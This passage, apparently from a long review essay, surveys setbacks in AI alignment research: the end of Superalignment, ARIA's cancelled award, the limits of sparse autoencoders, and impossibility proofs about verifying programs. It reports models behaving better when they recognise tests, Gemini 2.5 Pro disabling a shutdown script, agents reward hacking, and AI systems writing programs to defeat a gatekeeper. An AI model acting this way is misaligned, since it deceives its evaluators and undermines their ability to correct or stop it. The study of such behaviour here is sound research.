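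The small number of attempts is a good reason to doubt that alignment is intractable in general. Researchers in the 1960s failed to train neural networks with several layers, but a fairly simple method later worked. The small number of attempts is a weaker reply to MIRI's claim about time, because nobody can schedule a conceptual breakthrough. If only a dozen or so people have tried, announcing such a conclusion is also risky, because losing even a few potential researchers matters. One commenter complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone else replied that MIRI should do what it thought would work, and not pretend to be hopeful so that others would keep trying.

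### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. People cannot reliably check research they don't understand, so other AI systems would help them judge it. The team would search the new system's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and would train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. A footnote defined success as providing evidence that convinced machine learning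 and safety researchers the problem had been solved. If the team could not reach very high confidence, OpenAI hoped the findings would at least help everyone plan.

In December 2023 the team tested a small version of the problem people will one day face in supervising systems more capable than themselves. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. They trained GPT-4 on the weaker model's answers, which were often wrong, with a technique that favoured GPT-4's own answers when its confidence in them was high. On language tasks, the trained model performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability. The result was promising, but this was an early test on a simplified problem and fell far short of showing whether the plan would work.

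Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that week and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Six anonymous sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors. Most of these sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

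OpenAI also had not explained how it would calculate the 20%. A source told Kahn that the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, nobody could have proved before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In posts quoted by The Blaze, he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities". Sutskever, by contrast, said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally and was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

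OpenAI told Axios that it had been integrating its long-term safety team's work more deeply into its other research teams for weeks (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that rigorous testing and "empirical understanding" should guide safety work. Kahn took this as a shift from theorising about future systems to testing current ones. That would be a scientific reason of a sort for disbanding the team, but the Superalignment plan had also relied on experiments with current models.

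Nobody involved said that the approach had failed or that a better one had replaced it, so this was not a scientific concession. Leike went to Anthropic, another AI company, to continue the same kind of research, and Sutskever started a company whose only goal is safe superintelligence. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The refused requests for computing power are consistent with that, but OpenAI could also have still cared about the risk and wanted the processors for its products. Either way, the decision was about priorities, and outsiders learned almost nothing about whether the idea would have worked, as with Livermore's mirror machine.

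OpenAI's departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which might have further limited what people learned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the agreements. By August 2024 several more of the researchers had left, including Collin Burns, the lead author of the December experiment (Fortune, 2024). The four-year period would have ended in July 2027.

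### ARIA cancels an award before making it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research, stopped part of its alignment work before the main spending began. Its Safeguarded AI program aimed to put mathematical checks on powerful AI systems. Researchers would, for example, write a model of how an electricity grid behaves and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose actions, each with a proof that it was safe according to the model, and software called a gatekeeper would check the proof.

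One part of the program was meant to develop the machine learning this required. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to award £18 million to a single nonprofit with strong governance and security. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due.

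The program's director, David Dalrymple, described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He mentioned to two colleagues that he would more likely than not select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could do this so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call.

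Dalrymple's reason was that AI companies would soon supply most of what the award would have paid for. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, showed the same trend. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without ARIA's help. The program shifted to making its mathematical tools useful for more kinds of work, such as proving that the software protecting a computer network has no exploitable flaws.

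A method fails when it does not do what its supporters promised, and is overtaken when others produce the same result sooner or more cheaply, as the makers of ordinary workstations did with Symbolics' Lisp machines. ARIA's award can't have failed, because the research never began. Instead, Dalrymple changed his estimate of what the research would add.

That forecast has held up well on proofs, as OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication showed a year later. But the original plan required more than better proofs. A proof that an action is safe is only as good as the model of the grid it relies on, and someone still has to write that model and show that it is accurate. ARIA had also wanted a nonprofit with strict governance to develop these capabilities, and a more capable commercial model does not provide that.

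It also helped that someone who was not running the program suggested stopping, which is the usual safeguard against escalation of commitment. Dalrymple had already concluded that the award was probably not worth making, but he had assumed that the selection had to be completed. He lost little by agreeing, since he kept the program and could spend its money on something he thought more useful. ARIA published his reasons the same month. They relied largely on public measurements, whereas MIRI's explanation depended on research that nobody outside could read.

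### Has the field been solving the wrong problems?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that giving up on the right problems has become normal. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to make an AI system report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and changes career. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and gets some small results. His funders can see those results, so he stays. Wentworth argues that after this has happened to enough newcomers, most people in the field work on problems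 where progress is easy, whether or not the problems matter.

Wentworth also thinks that researchers avoid the hardest questions when they see no way to begin, and then find reasons why an easier question is enough. He suggests recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing one.

The selection effect is plausible, and Carnap's program drifted in a similar way. It also means that outsiders rarely hear about correct concessions, because Alice publishes nothing. But Wentworth acknowledges that the effect would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones, so his claim that they are mostly the wrong ones needs separate arguments, which he left to other essays. One critical reviewer replied that much of what he describes is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that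 he was wrong about the technical background of some recruits. A more favourable reviewer liked the diagnosis but thought that people can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

Many alignment researchers hoped to advance safety faster than they advanced AI's abilities. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that they did much to bring about the opposite. His main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Its developers saw it as a step towards supervising more capable systems, but it also made models much more useful. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training.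 OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew billions of dollars into AI.

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of the method, disputes its importance. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo considers the comparison with the larger model strong evidence against this. However, that comparison can't show how the public would have reacted to a different product.

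Ngo also scorns a common argument for speeding up AI, that using up the easy improvements now will prevent a more sudden jump later. Different people used it to justify better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness. Each assumed that something else would hold progress back, and together they left little that could. He objects that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and that their colleagues failed to hold them to account, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He thinks it is "time to give up" on alignment research as a rallying cry, but still regards the underlying problem as real and extremely important. He would rather people stated in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admitted when those beliefs turned out to be false. The alternative he favours includes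 agent foundations, the older of MIRI's two lines of research, which he now works on.

Other researchers have concluded from the same AI assistants that alignment is going better than they feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research when current methods would probably be enough (Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, 2026). MIRI had turned away from technical research for almost the opposite reason. Garriga-Alonso argues that models trained on huge amounts of human writing already understand human values fairly well, and he thinks AI improves gradually enough for developers to learn from many failures. In January 2026, two months after ARIA's cancellation, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

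Even a 5% chance of extinction is large, and the evidence behind the optimism comes from systems that people can mostly supervise. Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said the basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but much of this would stop working once models were far more capable than people.

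Some areas of mathematics may already have reached that stage, but a computer can check an AI system's proof. There is no comparable way to check whether an AI system has given honest advice or done its research in good faith, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that current methods will keep working in those areas.

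## Sparse autoencoders: an agenda tested against a simple baseline

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that *sparse autoencoders*, a method they had spent much of the previous year developing, had performed worse than a far simpler method. This is probably the most clearly measured setback for any alignment agenda. Sparse autoencoders are used in *interpretability*, research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Alignment researchers want such explanations because a model could behave well in every test and still have some other aim, which its internal activity might reveal.

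### More concepts than neurons

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the wrong unit for explaining a network, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For the same study, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not guess what it represented.

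The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per neuron, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. If each concept has its own direction in that space, the layer can store far more concepts than it has neurons. The directions overlap, but the concepts interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are active at once.

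Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts as directions. Cats have the direction (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and legal terms (0.6, 0.8). A contract that activates "legal terms" with strength 5 produces the activity 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both neurons fire, although the contract mentions no cats or cars. Someone studying only the first neuron would find that it responds to both cats and contracts.

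A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activity of the first. Its *encoder* turns the activity x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and its *decoder* tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b, and each column of W_dec ends up as the direction of one feature. The aim is to make this loss as small as possible:

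‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size.

In the example, suppose the encoder multiplies (3, 4) by each concept's direction, number by number, adds the results, multiplies the sum by 5 and subtracts 20. Cats get 5 × 3 − 20 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0. Cars get 5 × 4 − 20 = 0. Legal terms get 5 × (1.8 + 3.2) − 20 = 5, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. Cats at strength 3 plus cars at strength 4 would also rebuild it exactly, so both readings have zero reconstruction error and differ only in the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for cats and cars and 0.5 for legal terms, so training favours legal terms, the right answer.

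Nobody knows the true features of a real network. A typical autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features. People then use the texts that activate each feature to guess what it means, or have another model do so. Early results were encouraging. On the scale where the median neuron scored 0, the median feature scored 12. Researchers soon trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

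*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) also gave early evidence of trouble. It estimated that when researchers replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported this loss on a scale that made it look small.

### The test on harmful prompts

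Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind could not directly check the features their autoencoders found, because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make some useful task easier if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals. They chose the task of detecting from a prompt whether the user wanted to do harm, which anyone can describe without mentioning interpretability.

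The baseline was a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity and compares it with a threshold. Rosenblatt's simplest perceptron worked in much the same way. Researchers set the probe's weights using labelled examples. The team compared this baseline with a *sparse probe*, which could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, though not on familiar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

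Both probes read the activity of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful requests in *jailbreaks*, text meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards, for instance by asking it to play a character. The team also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only for their word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

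The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No single feature of the autoencoder could fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity lost less than 0.001 on the training prompts but 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction was missing some of the information needed for the task.

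The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing misleading clues in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the two training collections well because all the questions were in the harmless one. The team removed clues like this, which also made the linear probe more reliable, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. But another group had already found such clues by simpler methods.

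Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but would not have changed direction because of it alone. Other groups had also been disappointed when they tried autoencoders for classifying text, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The successes mostly came from narrow or artificial settings. The team therefore gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", kept them as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The team did not call the autoencoders' flaws permanent, since it is very hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one.

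### Why the team could tell

These researchers had a stake in the method, having trained and released a large public set of autoencoders called GemmaScope. They could still tell that it was doing worse than a linear probe, because a probe takes almost no compute to train and the harmful-prompt task had correct labels that did not depend on autoencoders.

Researchers judged a new design by how accurately it rebuilt the activity with a given number of active features, and by this measure designs kept improving. But nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. Members of Carnap's program likewise kept solving problems without finding out whether the solutions mattered.

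The team also had somewhere to publish results that it thought were a poor fit for a paper. It posted them as a collection of "snippets" on a forum for alignment researchers, where an editor promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results and explained how far they had changed the team's mind. A biomedical or economics journal might well have rejected it. The researchers did not have to give up much, since their skills were still useful for other research on how models work internally. MIRI's private project, by contrast, had neither a baseline nor a public record.

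### From reverse engineering to proxy tasks

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a larger change. It had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but it would now work on problems with a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test yet. Looking back, the team thought its first six months of work on autoencoders had taught it little about whether they could make a model's activity readable, because it had been measuring how accurately they reconstructed that activity.

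Its main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved better when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity that represented "this is a test", the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features worked no better for this than directions found by simpler methods.

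Sometimes the best method does not involve examining the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had caused the behavior. After they rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could pass a test and still miss every careful deception. The team therefore advised researchers to keep checking whether progress on the task still meant progress toward the goal. It also advised giving an open-ended exploration about two weeks to show promise.

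One critic thought this kind of planning would steer people away from the most important discoveries. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagreed about how many. But it thought too many already did so because they enjoyed it, and that the hard part was knowing which ideas deserved such patience.

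The objection is a good reason to fund some research without a known use, but a weaker defence of autoencoders, because many of their supporters had expected them to be useful for nearly everything else in interpretability.

### What the test did not judge

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions drawn from the harmful-prompt task. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not have produced a better sparse probe. In his view, the team had tested a different hypothesis, that a classifier performs better in new situations if it relies on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the features are. He also thought that when a method that explains nothing performs best, people should think less of interpretability in general, not only of autoencoders.

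Marks preferred a test in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. In his group's example, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the gender features without needing data that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but still thought the approach could solve problems that almost no other method could.

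Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that his opinion rested on many results and that detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about. He would have been satisfied if the autoencoders had come close to the linear probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor autoencoders or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The team had already conceded part of Marks's argument, saying it was no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat the probe.

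The test is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect harmful prompts, but much weaker evidence that their features are wrong. Marks himself thought people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything in a model had good reason to be disappointed.

Both sides agreed that autoencoders can help when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Researchers have used them to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and to show that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person. A linear probe can't be used for this kind of discovery, because someone first has to choose a concept and label examples of it. But in the hidden-goal exercise, searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

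*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a newer tool for the same job. It still compresses a model's activity and rebuilds it, but it uses ordinary text instead of a list of features. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline methods.

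### Almost as good with random parts

The DeepMind test left open whether the features were real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this using synthetic data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by mixing about 20 of them. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on this data.

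When some directions appeared much more often than others, as happens in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activity, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. They mainly found the most common directions, because rebuilding a common one reduces the average error more than rebuilding a rare one. This bias is worrying for safety work because the concept that matters may be one the model rarely uses.

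The second experiment used real language models. Korznikov and colleagues set either the feature directions or the encoder weights at random, then partly or completely prevented training from changing them. If scoring well on the usual measures depends on learning real features, these restricted autoencoders should score much worse than normal ones.

| Measure | Random baseline | Normal autoencoder |
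|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a description predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline that came closest was only partly random, though. Training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from where it started. That leaves a good deal of room for learning, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Autoencoders whose directions were fixed explained only 0.58 of the variance and scored about 0.6 on changing facts. The experiment therefore shows that the usual measures barely distinguish a normal autoencoder from a badly restricted one, but it does not show that the normal autoencoder's features are no better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues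 likewise describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

Other interpretability methods have the same weakness. Several popular ones can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to human emotions because they deliberately used the standard statistics of the day. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against an alternative, such as one the same method produces for an untrained network.

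### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they had given up on reading neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that giving up had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first persuaded many people of superposition, in which a network seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks the team misread that circuit, and knows of no other example that fits.

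Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look mixed began with a single idea and extended to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and what he treats as a single job.

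His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, since most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron.

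inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models. In each of the four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word. But they needed more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a person tracing one of its predictions would have far more to read. Another reply, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability was meant to anticipate problems nobody had seen yet. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those.

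Work at Anthropic supports Cammarata on the main point. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

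If these findings hold up, researchers were wrong to give up on neurons. They drew conclusions about neural networks in general from an old image model and a very small language model, much as readers of *Perceptrons* had applied its theorems too broadly. Autoencoders would then have used a lot of compute to solve a problem that large models mostly don't have.

The linear probe is still a baseline for readable neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for discovery, helping an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Goodfire also still uses probes, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes some that catch AI agents cheating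 on their tasks and need little enough computation to run while the agents work.

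## Proofs that alignment is impossible, and what they show

If somebody proved alignment impossible, researchers could concede the problem as mathematicians conceded squaring the circle, without waiting for each agenda to fail. Several researchers claim to have such a proof. Most of their arguments start from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

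### From halting to harm

The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They imagine a checker called Harm. Given any program and any input, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. Anyone who had Harm could also find out whether any program stops:

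1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I in a sealed simulation, where T can't affect anything outside, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T never stops, the new program never gets that far. It is therefore harmful exactly if T stops.
4. Give the new program's code to Harm. The answer reveals whether T stops, and nobody has to run the new program.

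Since Turing showed that no program can do this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can run any program, that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Their strict definition of containment requires a control method to stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an overcautious method that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones.

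In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then the property is *undecidable*, meaning that no checker gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. The proof is almost the same. A program that runs forever without doing anything either has the property or lacks it, and some second program has the opposite answer. A third program can be written that silently runs T on I and, if T stops, then behaves like the second. If T never stops, the third program does nothing forever. Checking whether the third program has the property would therefore again reveal whether T stops.

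So no checker can decide for every program whether it is honest, obedient or aligned, under any definition of those words based on behaviour. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which anyone can measure.

### A heater that is easy to check

Rice's theorem is about checkers that must work for every program. It does not make any particular program hard to check. Here is one that controls a heater:

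1. Read the requested temperature.
2. If it is above 60 degrees, change it to 60.
3. Set the heater to the result.

At step 3 the number is either a request no higher than 60 or 60 itself, so the program never sets the heater above 60. This short proof covers infinitely many possible requests without any tests.

It still works if a computer that can run any program chooses the temperature, as long as the computer's only connection to the outside world is this heater and every request goes through steps 2 and 3. Nobody can predict in general what the computer will request, but the heater still never goes above 60. Being able to run any program therefore doesn't make a system impossible to verify.

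Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that a superintelligence that can only adjust a heater is of little use. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs wide access to the world. This is a serious objection, because "harm" is much harder to define than "above 60 degrees" and most useful actions could cause some harm. But the objection concerns how much usefulness a verified system would have to give up, which their theorem does not measure.

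Some short programs are hard to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but a larger one could exist. A later proof could make such a program verifiable. Nobody could have certified a similar program that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem until Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s showed that it would never find one.

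### What a gatekeeper can still do

Pérez-Acle studied a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run, so that none of them opens a safe. If a program will ever open the safe, running it in a sandbox for long enough will reveal this, but no method can eventually confirm every program that will never open it.

Any checker that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program about as long as the checker itself. This program searches for the checker's approval of the program's own code, and does something unsafe only if it finds that approval. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the checker never approves it. The program therefore searches forever and never does anything unsafe.

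A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program, since a program could run a faster checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for only 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is limited comfort, since a capable AI system trying to get past the checker might write such a program.

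The gatekeeper can respond by rejecting whatever it can't verify. Linux already does this with some extensions to the core of the operating system, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program planned to require a proof with every action. Pérez-Acle proves that such a gatekeeper will always reject infinitely many safe programs. Whether the programs it accepts are useful enough is a practical question.

### Systems that are guaranteed to stop

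In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem but remain hopeful, since the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. They want developers to build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever training produces.

Melo and colleagues mainly require that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications. If its input has a fixed length, somebody could in principle test every possible input, but this is infeasible in practice because an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. They therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard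 response instead. An agent that runs a network in a loop might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop.

This works like the heater's limit, and it proves that every output satisfies the judge. But Melo and colleagues assume that a judge that captures what people want already exists, and they call writing one the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve a series of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they said explicitly that making alignment decidable does not solve it. Their answer refutes the argument from undecidability but leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved.

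In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that stopping is not enough. He grants that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system, though this may take far too long. But he proves that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. He adds that if a system rewrites itself by a rule that sometimes breaks a safety property, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next rewrite will break it. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

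That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Suppose that every day the heater program rewrites how it chooses a temperature, but never changes steps 2 and 3. It keeps changing forever, yet provably never sets the heater above 60. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, though this would also prevent some self-improvement.

He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and so just as hard to certify. He overlooks proof checkers, which can be small enough for people to verify and still check the work of a far more capable system, though only on formally stated claims.

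*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) presents a proof, based on Gödel's and Turing's theorems, that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. It recommends relying on a variety of competing AI agents so that none becomes dominant. But undecidability shows only that no method can predict what every such system will do, not that every such system will misbehave. The paper's experiment doesn't show that misalignment is inevitable either. In ten debates on ethical topics, openly available models changed their opinions more under pressure from contrarian agents than commercial models did. This measures how easily models change what they say, not whether competition between them prevents harm.

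Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar ideas to prove a more modest result. If an AI system never makes a false claim and people can trust that it doesn't, then people can solve some problems that the system can't. The system can still be accurate by declining to answer them, so the proof rules out only a system that combines perfect reliability with human ability at every task.

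### When the obstacle is cost

For neural networks of limited size, the amount of computation needed to check alignment matters more than undecidability. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a 2026 result by Agarwal about deciding whether a network satisfies an alignment property on every possible input. Even for simple networks, this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Großmann points out that this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out restricted systems and properties that are easy to check.

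Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies a different cost, the communication needed for people and AI systems to agree. A person and an AI system begin with different beliefs about a task and exchange messages. They succeed if their estimates of its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, end up within ε of each other, with a probability of failure below δ. Both are honest, rational and willing to cooperate, so real cases should be harder. If the task has D possible states, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

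D + 1/(ε²δ²).

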